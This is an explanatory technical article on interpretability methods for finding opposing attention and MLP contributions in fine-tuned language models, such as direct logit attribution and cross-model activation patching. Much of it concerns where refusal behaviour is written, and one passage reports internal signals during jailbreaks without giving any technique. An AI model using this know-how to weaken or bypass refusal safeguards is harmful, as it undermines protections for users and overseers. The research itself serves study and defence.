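# Opposing attention and MLP contributions in fine-tuned language models: how to find them and tell which prevails

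## What a transformer layer adds up, and when two of its parts counteract each other

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Developers first train it on a very large general corpus, then usually fine-tune it on a smaller set of chosen examples so that it follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests or picks up some other behaviour. The fine-tuned model has the same architecture as the base model, which is the model before fine-tuning, and differs only in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

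Fine-tuning changes weights in many separate components, and nothing forces those changes to agree. Training scores the final answer, so the score can be just as good when one component pushes against the new behaviour, provided another pushes for it harder. The observed behaviour is then the net effect of opposing parts. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal computations, has tools for finding this kind of opposition. They rely on the fact that the components of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, combine by addition.

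### One layer, two additions

The model keeps a running vector at every token position, a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta). The vector begins as a representation of the token. Each component then computes something from it and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. A component "reads" from the stream when it takes the stream as input, and "writes" to it when it adds a vector to it.

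One layer writes twice:

x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The next layer starts from x″ and does the same, so the final stream equals the starting vector plus the outputs of every attention block and every MLP block (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens through several heads that run in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the current position and the ones before it, takes a weighted mix of their contents, and writes a transformed version of that mix to the current position. The block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs. The MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, passes these through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.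 Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. Each neuron writes a fixed output vector scaled by its activation, so an MLP's output is also a sum over small parts. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests these two units, heads and neurons. They are convenient units but not units of meaning, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a single neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts.

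The MLP reads x′, the stream after attention has written to it. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) writes the whole layer as x + Attention(x) + MLP(x + Attention(x)), where the attention output appears both as a term in the sum and in the MLP's input. So although the layer adds the two outputs, changing the attention output will generally change the MLP's output too, even if the MLP's weights stay the same.

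After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the stream, and a matrix then turns it into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The model converts these into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a difference of 3 makes one token about 20 times as likely as the other. For a fixed input, Barez and colleagues treat the normalisation as a single scaling factor that reweights each component's contribution. Because that factor is positive, it can change the size of a component's direct effect on the logits but not its sign.

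### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning changes a weight matrix W₀ in the base model to W₀ + ΔW, where the weight difference ΔW is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights. Every matrix in every attention and MLP block has its own ΔW, and full fine-tuning can change all of these matrices.

Low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. It freezes the base weights and trains only a low-rank difference ΔW = BA, where B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. For a square matrix of width 12,288, the size in GPT-3, a rank-2 adapter has about 49,000 entries, compared with about 151 million in the full matrix. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the base model at first, and any later difference between them comes from training.

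Adapter placement determines which weights training can change, and therefore where it can write a conflict. Hu and colleagues put adapters only on the attention matrices and froze the MLPs. In such a model the MLP's ΔW is exactly zero, so any MLP that opposes the trained behaviour does so with its old weights, in response to a changed input. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes a later trend toward adapters on all layers. In its experiments, attention-only adapters did worse than MLP-only ones even with about the same number of trainable parameters. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structure, so a pattern of opposition in a LoRA adapter is at best a hypothesis about a fully fine-tuned model.

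### Contribution, counteraction and dominance

Measuring whether a component pushes for or against a behaviour requires a number that scores the behaviour, called the readout. The simplest readout is the logit of one answer minus the logit of another, such as "refuse" minus "comply". *Alignment is Localized* (2025) uses the log-probability of a response that people preferred minus that of one they did not, and compares base and tuned models on this difference.

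A component's contribution is the signed change in the readout attributed to it. Two components counteract each other when their contributions to the same readout, on the same inputs, have opposite signs. The component whose contribution is larger in absolute value is dominant, and it sets the sign of their sum. For example, suppose the readout is "refuse" minus "comply", and in some layer the attention block contributes −2 and the MLP block contributes +5. The two blocks counteract each other, the MLP dominates, and the layer's net contribution is +3, toward refusal.

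Something close to this happens in real models. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) score how strongly the stream supports refusal words over compliance words before and after each block. They then subtract the average change in this score on harmless prompts from the average change on harmful ones. In six Qwen models with their reasoning mode switched off, measured just before the first word of the answer, the median was +13.94 for the MLP blocks and −1.47 for the attention blocks. By these medians, the two counteract each other and the MLP blocks prevail by a wide margin. But each model's figures are sums over all its layers, so attention and MLP may not oppose each other inside any single layer. The two medians are also taken separately over the six models, so together they may not describe any one model.

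The same method applies to preferences, including a model's values. As a working definition, a model's values are its stable tendencies to favour some considerations over others in its answers, such as long-term benefit over short-term gain. This definition describes behaviour across many inputs and leaves open whether anything inside the model amounts to wanting.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) studies that example with answers labelled "short" and "long". Its experiments copy an MLP's output from a run on one version of a prompt into a run on another version. At layer 35, the copied output pushed the model away from "short" where "short" was correct, and toward "short" where "long" was correct. So the sign of a block's contribution can change with the prompt, even for one readout. The definition of counteraction therefore requires the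 same inputs, because positive and negative contributions can cancel in an average over different prompts and make a strong contribution look like none.

### Three claims that sound alike

"Attention and the MLP oppose each other" can mean at least three things:

- **Opposed directions:** the two output vectors point in opposite directions in the residual stream.
- **Opposed effects:** the two outputs move a readout in opposite directions.
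- **Opposed weight changes:** the ΔW that training gave to one component moves the readout one way, and the ΔW that it gave to the other moves it the other way.

Only opposed weight changes mean that fine-tuning wrote a conflict into the model.

Opposed directions are common and arise without fine-tuning. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the outputs of different layers, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. Adjacent layers averaged around −0.2 in five of seven open-weight model families, whereas independent random vectors of 4,096 dimensions would typically fall within 0.02 of zero. MLP outputs were also anti-correlated with the output of the attention block just before them. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through pretraining and had begun to appear at 21%. It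 may mostly serve to clear space in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues had already seen hints that some heads and neurons do this by reading information and writing its negative.

The angle between the attention and MLP vectors also doesn't determine whether their effects on a behaviour oppose each other. Consider a stream with only two dimensions, where the readout is the first coordinate. If attention writes (1, 3) and the MLP writes (1, −3), the vectors point in nearly opposite directions (cosine −0.8), but both raise the readout by 1. If attention writes (−2, 4) and the MLP writes (5, 4), the cosine is mildly positive, about 0.2, but the effects are −2 and +5, as in the earlier example. Real streams have thousands of dimensions, most of which barely affect any given readout, so either case can easily occur.

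When parts of a fine-tuned model have opposing effects on its behaviour, fine-tuning is not necessarily the cause, because the model inherits any opposing effects its base model had. A well-known test asks GPT-2, a small older model, to finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) reports that two heads in layer 9 (9.9 and 9.6) raise the logit of the right name over the wrong one, while heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower it. The opposing heads are in different layers, and nobody had fine-tuned the model for this task.

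A fine-tuned model can also acquire new effects in parts that training did not change. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) studied models with adapters only on the attention matrices, intervening on each block's output in turn and measuring how far the prediction shifted. The MLP blocks accounted for 58.4% of the measured effect and attention for 41.6%. These shares measure the size of the effects but not their sign, though they do show that a frozen MLP can carry much of an adapter's effect. Sun and colleagues warn more generally that a component that looks critical from its activations may only be collecting or amplifying a signal that arose upstream.

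Fine-tuning can also push the two blocks in opposite directions without making their contributions oppose each other, and looking at the fine-tuned model alone won't reveal this. Suppose a base model's attention block contributes +4 and its MLP +1, and fine-tuning changes these to +2 and +4 by changing each block's own weights. Both contributions are still positive, but training changed the attention contribution by −2 and the MLP contribution by +3.

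Testing for opposed weight changes therefore takes both models, and researchers do it by swapping activations or weights between them. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. They tested the hybrids on harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other one answered. With one pair of 7-billion-parameter models and one set of 30 such prompts, copying only the attention weights produced 5 refusals, and copying only the MLP weights produced 19. Both sets of changes increased refusals when copied whole, so this test showed no conflict between attention and MLP. Some MLP changes did appear to oppose others. When the researchers added MLP weights in groups of four layers, each time choosing the group that gave the most refusals, refusals fell at some point in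 five of six searches. With 30 prompts or fewer per search, a drop of one or two refusals could be noise. A drop also shows only that a group of changes reduces refusals once the others are in place, and the same group might increase them on its own. Still, these results are evidence about the changes training made, which neither cosines nor contributions can provide. The drops concern MLP blocks at different depths and leave open whether attention and MLP conflict within one layer.

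### What a net score hides

Consider two models that score +3 on the same test prompts. In model A the MLP contributes +5 and attention −2. In model B the MLP contributes +3 and attention nothing. On the test they are indistinguishable. Now suppose that new prompts change how strongly one of the blocks responds:

| On the new prompts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | +3 | +3 |
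| MLP contribution falls by half | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| MLP contribution falls to 30% | −0.5 | +0.9 |
| Attention contribution doubles | +1 | +3 |
| Attention contribution vanishes | +5 | +3 |

Model A's behaviour reverses in a case where model B's only weakens. If the opposing part stops contributing, model A's behaviour also becomes more extreme than model B's. Counteraction therefore does not always make a behaviour fragile, but it does make model A's behaviour depend on two parts, whereas model B's depends on one.

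The table assumes that changing one block's contribution leaves the other's unchanged, which may not hold in a real model. Patrawala and colleagues doubled one layer's output and found that the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output, the next layer wrote partly in the direction of what was missing, most clearly early in the network. If attention's −2 were removed from model A, the MLP, which reads what attention writes, might no longer contribute +5.

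Weng and colleagues found a related ambiguity in jailbreaks, prompts worded to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. In some jailbreaks, the harmfulness signal in the attention outputs and the MLPs' push toward refusal were both weak. In others, the signal was stronger, but the push was still weaker than on harmful prompts that the model refused. The model complied in both cases, so a log of its answers would not distinguish them. These two measurements are only analogous to models A and B, because they are not opposing contributions to one readout. However, they come from real models, whereas the table is only arithmetic.

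## Measuring which way attention and the MLP push the answer

Two models with the same net score can differ internally, and telling them apart requires measuring each block's contribution separately. The method that takes the least compute runs one model once, without swapping any parts. A researcher reads the residual stream just before and just after a block writes to it, each time as if the model had to answer from that point, and attributes the change to the block.

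### Reading the stream through the vocabulary

The matrix that produces the logits holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of that vector and the final stream. Because the final stream is a sum of block outputs, the logit is a sum too. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) gives the decomposition with normalisation left aside. In simplified notation it is:

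logit(y) = u(y) · x₀ + u(y) · a₁ + u(y) · m₁ + u(y) · a₂ + u(y) · m₂ + …

Here u(y) is the vector for token y, x₀ is the starting stream, and a₁ and m₁ are the vectors that the first layer's attention and MLP blocks write. For the readout "refuse" minus "comply", the relevant direction is w = u(refuse) − u(comply), and a block that writes the vector c contributes w · c. This calculation is called direct logit attribution.

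The logit lens, a closely related method, applies the same matrix to the whole stream partway through the network. Subtracting the reading before a block from the reading after it gives w · (x + c) − w · x = w · c, so without normalisation the two methods give exactly the same result. With normalisation, their results can differ even in sign.

### A remembered fact against a copied falsehood

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), an early use of the method to compare attention with MLPs, did not involve fine-tuning. It tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall "Apple" or copy "Google", and it favoured the copied word in 96% of cases. The measure was the copied word's logit minus the true word's.

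Attention blocks moved this readout more than MLP blocks in almost every layer. Layers 0 to 4 contributed almost nothing, and later layers mostly favoured the copied word, but the last attention block pushed the other way by about 0.8. When Ortu and colleagues split the attention blocks into heads, heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for about 70% of the total negative contribution. The same two heads lower the correct name's logit in the sentence about Mary and John. Here they attend to "Google" and lower its logit but do little to raise that of "Apple". Heads 10.0 and 10.10 push strongly for the copied word, so layer 10's attention block contains opposing heads, and a score for the whole block gives only their net effect.

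Multiplying by five the attention from heads 10.7 and 11.10 to the false word raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%, which supported the reading.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the work and found a flaw in the data. Every prompt should have used a fact that the model completes correctly when no false sentence precedes it, but only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 small did. After they filtered the prompts again, the main result held, with attention blocks peaking at about 1.3 and MLP blocks at about 0.7. In Llama 3.1 8B they could not find a small set of decisive heads, and adjusting the most influential ones raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. They were wary of extending their conclusions to fine-tuned models because they had studied only base models.

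### Refusal in 18 pairs of models

Weng and colleagues extended the method to fine-tuning. They compared 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters, to their instruction-tuned versions. Their prompts were 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones with closely matched sentence structure.

Their readout, the refusal evidence score (RES), uses eight refusal words, among them "Sorry", "cannot" and "unable", and eight compliance words, among them "Sure", "Here" and "Step". They normalise the stream h, turn it into logits, and compute:

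RES(h) = log(sum of e^logit over the refusal words) − log(sum of e^logit over the compliance words)

This is the logarithm of the odds of a refusal word against a compliance word, if the model had to answer from h. The refusal writing score (RWS) of a block is the change in RES when the block writes. In the notation x, x′ and x″ for the stream before attention, between the two blocks and after the MLP:

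RWS(attention) = RES(x′) − RES(x)

RWS(MLP) = RES(x″) − RES(x′)

The scores of all blocks add up to the final RES minus the starting one, so nothing goes missing and nothing counts twice.

The measure is again the gap between a block's average contribution to the refusal score on harmful prompts and its average on harmless ones. Taking the gap cancels any push that the block gives equally on every prompt. A negative gap means that the block works against separating harmful from harmless requests, but it doesn't show that the block pushes against refusing the harmful ones. For example, an attention block that adds 1 to the refusal score on harmful prompts and 2.5 on harmless ones has a gap of −1.5, although it pushes toward refusal in both cases.

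The MLP gap, summed over layers, was larger in the fine-tuned model than in the base model in all 18 pairs. The summed attention gap was larger in the fine-tuned model in 12 of the 18. The MLP sum exceeded the attention sum in every fine-tuned model.

The figures of 13.94 for MLPs and −1.47 for attention, from the six Qwen models with reasoning switched off, are medians of these sums. The MLP blocks raise the odds of a refusal word over a compliance word about a million times more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, and the attention blocks divide that factor by a little over four. With reasoning switched on, the MLP sum stayed low at the three points that Weng and colleagues sampled inside the reasoning, then jumped to a median of 16.76 where the answer began.

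### How much of the push cancels out

A net sum of +2 could come from layers that all push gently the same way or from large pushes that nearly cancel. To separate these cases, Weng and colleagues add up the negative gaps of one block type across layers, add up the positive ones, and divide:

cancellation ratio = total size of the negative gaps ÷ total size of the positive gaps

A ratio of 0 means that no layer pushes backward, and a ratio of 1 means that the two totals cancel. Above 1, the backward pushes outweigh the forward ones, so the net sum is negative.

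For MLPs, the ratio of backward to forward push fell from 0.78 in the base models to 0.32 in the fine-tuned ones. After subtracting the backward push, each unit of forward push left 0.22 units before fine-tuning and 0.68 after it. For attention, the ratio fell from 1.66 to 1.20, so the fine-tuned attention blocks still pushed backward overall, by 0.2 units for every unit of forward push.

Blocks with no consistent relation to refusal should also have a ratio near 1, because their random pushes toward and away from it would be about equal. The fine-tuned models' ratio of 1.20 is therefore weak evidence that attention as a whole opposes refusal, and better evidence that attention has no consistent direction. The ratio was 1.66 in the base models, so attention already pushed against refusal more than toward it, and fine-tuning reduced that imbalance.

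Weng and colleagues checked whether the fine-tuned MLPs were simply writing more strongly in all directions by comparing the forward push on their word lists with the forward push on 16 control lists of the same size, drawn from the rest of the vocabulary. The MLP push rose from 1.10 times the median control in the base models to 4.20 times in the fine-tuned ones, while the attention push rose from 0.77 to 1.63 times. Fine-tuning made the output of both block types more specific to refusal, with a much larger change in the MLPs.

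These numbers don't show whether attention and the MLP oppose each other within a single layer. The ratio compares only attention blocks in different layers. The two sums compare attention with the MLPs, but only across the whole network. In the fine-tuned models, the final quarter of the layers supplied a median of 63.86% of the MLPs' forward push, up from 23.01% in the base models, but the sums don't show whether attention's backward pushes occur in those same layers.

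### How firm the signs are

The minus sign on attention depends on which words stand for refusal. Weng and colleagues repeated the sums in three fine-tuned models with three other readouts. One used only "I" as its refusal token, since typical refusals begin with it. The other two used the three or eight tokens that best separated each model's own refusals from its compliant answers, on prompts that appeared nowhere else in the analysis. Each cell gives the attention sum, then the MLP sum:

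| Readout | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original word lists | −0.05 / 12.32 | −1.94 / 16.73 | −1.46 / 18.28 |
| "I" | 3.84 / 11.10 | 0.47 / 15.39 | −2.19 / 19.57 |
| Three tokens from the model's answers | 0.47 / 14.65 | −0.52 / 15.40 | −0.83 / 19.50 |
| Eight tokens from the model's answers | 0.51 / 14.61 | 7.73 / 7.16 | 3.08 / 13.21 |

The MLP sum is positive in all twelve cells and larger than the attention sum in eleven, so it is fairly firmly established that MLPs dominate the writing of refusal in these models. The attention sum is negative in six cells and positive in six, with both signs occurring in each of the three models, so the results don't firmly establish that attention counteracts the MLPs.

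Some of the difference between base and fine-tuned models could also have come from the prompt, because only the fine-tuned models received requests in a chat format. To test this, Weng and colleagues gave both models in six pairs the same plain text and measured at the same position. The MLP sum was still larger after fine-tuning in all six pairs. It rose from 1.1 to 6.2 in Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.66 to 1.06 in Qwen3.5-9B. The shift toward late layers appeared in only two of the six pairs. This control covered the MLPs but not attention.

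### Early layers read poorly

The output matrix is trained on the final residual stream, so applying it to an early layer can miss information stored in directions that only later layers translate into words. Ortu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues saw practically no effect on either answer in the first 15 layers, and about half of the final logit values appeared in the last layer alone. They suspected that the method was failing to capture part of the process.

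A contribution near zero in an early layer can therefore mean either that the block doesn't push the answer or that its push isn't readable yet. Likewise, the contributions measured for the late MLPs in the refusal study may come from making readable a decision that earlier layers had already computed.

### Normalisation can change the sign

A single positive scaling factor cannot change the sign of a block's contribution, but the refusal writing score normalises the stream separately before and after each block, so a block can lower the readout just by increasing the norm of the rest of the stream.

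For example, suppose the stream has two dimensions, normalisation divides it by its length, and the readout is the first coordinate of the result. The stream starts at (3, 4), attention adds (2, 8) and the MLP adds (7, −7), so the final stream is (12, 5).

| How to assign credit | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scale, taken from the final stream | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Before and after, attention writes first | −0.22 | +0.54 |
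| Before and after, MLP writes first | −0.03 | +0.36 |

All three rows use the same vectors. Attention writes a positive amount along the readout and four times as much along the other direction. The larger component dilutes what was already there, so attention's credit becomes negative when the scale can change. The size of that negative credit depends on whether attention writes before or after the MLP.

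Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the size of this problem in GPT-2 small. They compared each attention head's contribution at a fixed scale with the change in the logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream and normalised again. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). When they retrained the model to work without normalisation, it fell to zero. If r is the final stream, c the head's output and σ the scale, their two formulas differ, apart from constants, by:

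error = w · (r − c) × (1/σ(r) − 1/σ(r − c))

The error is the rest of the stream's contribution multiplied by the change in scale that the head causes. It can be large even for a head that writes little along the readout, if the rest of the model strongly favours one answer.

Real models show reversed signs. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined heads in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small research model in which only the normalisation after those heads can respond to their removal. Deleting a head that directly supported the answer sometimes increased the answer's lead. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that act mostly by changing the scale, an effect that direct logit attribution can easily miss.

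The problem isn't always serious. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), which studies how the model completes year ranges, found that readings through the vocabulary matched the direct effects measured by intervention, except in magnitude. Such errors matter most when a contribution is small. They could easily reverse the sign of an attention sum of −1.5, but would have to be far larger to reverse the sign of an MLP sum of 14.

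### What attention starts and the MLPs finish

Direct logit attribution also measures only a block's direct effect on the answer. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) defines a unit's direct effect as the change in the output when that unit changes and every other unit keeps its value. The total effect also includes how later units respond. Only units at the position where the model is about to answer can have a direct effect, because information from earlier words has to pass through an attention head to get there. Direct logit attribution therefore misses the contribution of an MLP that detects a dangerous word in the middle of the prompt, even if that leads to a refusal.

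According to *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), a later head can cancel what an earlier head wrote, so that the earlier head's direct score has the opposite sign to its true causal contribution. If a head's output favours the answer only after a later MLP has transformed it, a linear reading at the head's own layer misses that effect entirely.

Weng and colleagues tested how much of attention's influence on refusal passes through later MLPs. They ran a harmful prompt and a matched harmless one, then copied the attention outputs of several middle layers from one run into the other at the position just before the answer, which shifted the refusal score. They then repeated the copy while holding the MLP outputs in a few later layers at their values from before the copy. They chose the layers using 50 pairs of prompts and measured the effect on 50 other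 pairs.

Restoring the MLPs removed 26.5% of the shift in Llama 3.1 8B, 79.4% in Qwen3-8B and 82.8% in Gemma 4 12B. Restoring the attention blocks in the same later layers removed 19.2% of the shift in Gemma but increased it by 15.4% in Llama and 34.6% in Qwen. In Llama and Qwen, the later attention blocks had been damping a signal from earlier attention blocks and could no longer do so once restored. The intervention shows this opposition between earlier and later attention blocks more directly than the signs of the sums do.

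The effect was only partly specific to the chosen layers. In a separate run on 100 pairs, restoring a random set of later MLPs also removed part of the shift. When the copy went from harmful prompts to harmless ones, random sets removed 30% of the shift in Qwen3-8B, compared with 65% for the chosen layers. In Gemma, random sets removed 74%, compared with 82% for the chosen layers. The pathway also varied between models. In Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning off, restoring the chosen MLPs removed only 19% of the shift in one direction and 11% in the other.

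In some models, copying the attention outputs changed the answers. Qwen3-8B refused 11 of 100 harmless requests normally, 39 after the copy and 14 once the later MLPs were restored. Gemma refused 14, 58 and 16. With the original word lists, the direct sum for Qwen3-8B's attention blocks is −1.94. That sum alone would suggest that copying attention outputs from harmful prompts reduces refusals, but the copy more than tripled them. The results don't contradict each other, because the sum covers all layers and the copy covered only a few.

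All of these copies were between two prompts in one fine-tuned model, so they show how that model produces a refusal but not which parts of the process came from fine-tuning. Finding that out requires copying between the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same prompt.

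## Swapping one component's activations between the base and the fine-tuned model

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced cross-model activation patching, which copies activations between a base model and its fine-tuned version. They used it to find out why training on arithmetic had also made models better at keeping track of objects.

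Each prompt places seven objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in box F" and so on) and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". The base model, Llama-7B, completed 66% of these sentences correctly, compared with 14% for guessing. Two versions fine-tuned on the same arithmetic data, Goat-7B with LoRA and FLoat-7B without it, both reached 82%.

Prakash and colleagues traced the task in Llama-7B to 72 attention heads in four groups. The value fetchers attend from the end of the prompt to the correct object and copy information about it to the end. The position transmitters supply the position that directs the value fetchers' attention. They found that copying the value fetchers' outputs from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B was enough to raise its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models, and that copying the position transmitters' outputs also raised it substantially.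 These gains overlap because the value fetchers' outputs already reflect the better position signal they receive.

Prakash and colleagues swapped only the activations of attention heads. They assumed that all the MLPs take part in the task and didn't swap their activations, so the results don't show whether the attention and MLP contributions reinforce or oppose each other.

### How to run a swap

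The procedure involves a donor, the model that supplies an activation, and a recipient, the model that receives it:

1. Run both models on exactly the same tokens. Record the readout of each and the donor's activation at the chosen site.
2. Run the recipient again on the same tokens and overwrite its activation at that site with the donor's.
3. Let all later components of the recipient recompute with their own weights.
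4. Record the new readout and compute the recovery.

Because both models receive the same input, any difference between their activations comes from their weights.

Recovery is the share of the gap between the two models that the swap closes:

recovery = (swapped readout − recipient's readout) ÷ (donor's readout − recipient's readout)

A recovery of 0% means the swap left the recipient's score unchanged, and 100% means the recipient now scores the same as the donor. Later components recompute their outputs after the swap, so recovery combines the copied activation's direct effect with its indirect effect through those components.

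Copying a component's activation from the fine-tuned model into the base model tests sufficiency, meaning whether that activation can produce the trained behaviour when everything else comes from the base model. Copying from the base model into the fine-tuned model tests necessity, meaning whether the behaviour disappears without the fine-tuned activation. The two tests can disagree. If either of two components can trigger a behaviour alone, each is sufficient and neither is necessary, so replacing only one of them in the fine-tuned model leaves the behaviour intact. If the behaviour requires both, each is necessary and neither is sufficient.

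**Site.** The choice of site determines how much the copy brings along:

| Site | What the copy contains |
|---|---|
| Whole residual stream after a layer | The starting vector plus everything that all blocks up to that layer wrote |
| Attention output of one layer | What that block wrote, including its response to changes upstream |
| MLP output of one layer | What that block wrote, including its response to changes upstream |
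| One attention head | That head's part of the attention output |
| Key-value cache | What later positions can read from earlier ones, in every layer |

A researcher can compare attention and MLP blocks only by swapping their outputs separately. To look for opposition within one layer, the researcher has to swap that layer's attention output and MLP output one at a time.

The swap can also be limited to a few directions within the residual stream. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), the base model's accuracy was 36.3%. Copying in the fine-tuned model's activations along one set of candidate directions raised it only to 37.3%, while copying them along the directions that separate the two models' activations raised it to 73.0%. A recovery near zero can therefore mean that the swap missed the directions that mattered.

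A swap can cover every token position or only some, such as the last token of the prompt. If the model writes a long answer, the researcher also has to decide whether to repeat the swap at each new token.

The method relies on both models encoding information in the same way. Prakash and colleagues point out that this isn't guaranteed, because fine-tuning could have moved the information into different directions or changed its scale. Their swaps worked, so the encodings in their models were at least compatible. When a swap fails, incompatible encodings are one possible reason.

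### Negative recovery and recovery above 100%

In the earlier example, fine-tuning lowers the attention contribution from +4 to +2 and raises the MLP contribution from +1 to +4. The readout rises from 5 to 6, a gap of 1. We assume that the contributions add and that neither block reacts to the other. Copying the fine-tuned attention output into the base model then gives 2 + 1 = 3, a recovery of −200%. Copying the fine-tuned MLP output instead gives 4 + 4 = 8, a recovery of 300%.

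Negative recovery suggests that training changed a component's output in a way that works against the trained behaviour. Recovery above 100% suggests that something else in the fine-tuned model normally counteracts the component's effect. In a purely additive model, the recoveries of all components sum to 100%, so if one exceeds 100%, at least one other must be negative.

Real components interact, and both results have other explanations. A fine-tuned component may help only alongside other fine-tuned components and do harm in the base model. The copied activations may also put the recipient model into a state it never reaches by itself, making its answers worse in general. Swapping both blocks together as well as separately helps distinguish these cases.

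Averaging can also produce a negative result. Sun and colleagues compute recovery for each prompt and average the results, so a prompt on which the two models barely differ can outweigh all the others. Suppose a swap moves the readout by 2 on a prompt with a gap of 4, and by −0.3 on a prompt with a gap of 0.1. The recoveries are 50% and −300%, and their average is −125%, which appears to show opposition. Dividing the total readout change by the total gap instead gives 1.7/4.1, or 41%, which appears to show support.

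### A swap that replaces too much

The Knobe effect is a bias in human moral judgement. People are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful than when it is beneficial, even if the person who caused it cared equally little in both cases. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested for this bias in base and fine-tuned versions of three models. They asked each model to rate from 0 to 10 how intentional the side effect was in 80 scenarios, half with a harmful side effect and half with a beneficial one. They repeated this 283 times per model to match the number of participants in an earlier study of people.

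The readout is the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for beneficial ones. Raimondi and colleagues then copied base activations into the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time, and reported the layer that left the smallest gap. The last column applies the recovery formula to their figures:

| Model | Base | Fine-tuned | After the best swap | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 | 118% |
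| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 | 104% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 | 114% |

All three recoveries exceed 100%, but this is weak evidence that the components oppose each other. The gap after swapping is the smallest of several dozen, one for each layer, so chance alone would tend to push it below the base model's gap. As written, the swapping algorithm also takes one answer per scenario instead of 283. A model that gives every scenario the same rating could also produce a gap of zero.

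The bigger limitation is that the algorithm swaps the entire residual stream. At layer 11, for instance, it passes the base model's residual stream to the fine-tuned layers from 12 onward, which is the same as running a hybrid model with base weights up to layer 11 and fine-tuned weights above it. This replaces every attention block and every MLP up to that point, so we can't tell from the result which of them mattered. We also can't isolate the effect of layer 11, because the swap removes the changes in all earlier layers too.

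Swapping activations after the last layer restores the base model's full computation, so recovery there has to be close to 100%. The informative result is how early the effect disappears. Raimondi and colleagues found low gaps at layer 11 of 32 in Llama, layer 15 of 32 in Mistral and layer 19 of 42 in Gemma. They place the bias in the middle to late layers, where the activations for harmful and beneficial scenarios differ most. But if the bias disappears when the first 11 layers of Llama revert to the base model, the 21 fine-tuned layers above them cannot produce it alone. The late layers may be expressing a bias that depends on changes in earlier layers.

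The swap removed the bias, but it also reversed much of fine-tuning's effect on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The scores of Llama, Mistral and Gemma moved 80%, 96% and 79% of the way back to those of their base models. Raimondi and colleagues describe the swap as surgical because average scores on four standard benchmarks fell by no more than 1.5 percentage points.

### A share that has no sign

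The shares of 58.4% for the MLPs and 41.6% for attention in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* do separate the two block types, but they cannot reveal opposition, either within a layer or across layers. The score behind them is:

score = | probability of the token with the full adapter − probability after the intervention |

The token is the one to which the adapted model assigns the highest probability. The vertical bars remove the sign on each prompt before averaging. If attention lowers a probability by 0.2 and the MLP raises it by 0.3, the shares are 40% and 60%, the same as if both had raised it by those amounts.

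A separate experiment in the same study is closer to cross-model activation patching. It records a block's output with the adapter switched off, then inserts that output into the adapted model on the same input. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, with adapters only on the attention query, key and value matrices, the MLP share was between 62.4% and 63.8% on three datasets.

The MLPs were frozen, so their whole share is a response to the output of the adapted attention blocks. Reference measurements without LoRA gave MLP shares of 56.2% to 60.0% on the same three datasets, so the adapter raised the share by only about 4 to 6 percentage points. The headline figure of 58.4% lies within the range measured without LoRA, and probably reflects how strongly this model's predictions depend on its MLPs more than what fine-tuning did.

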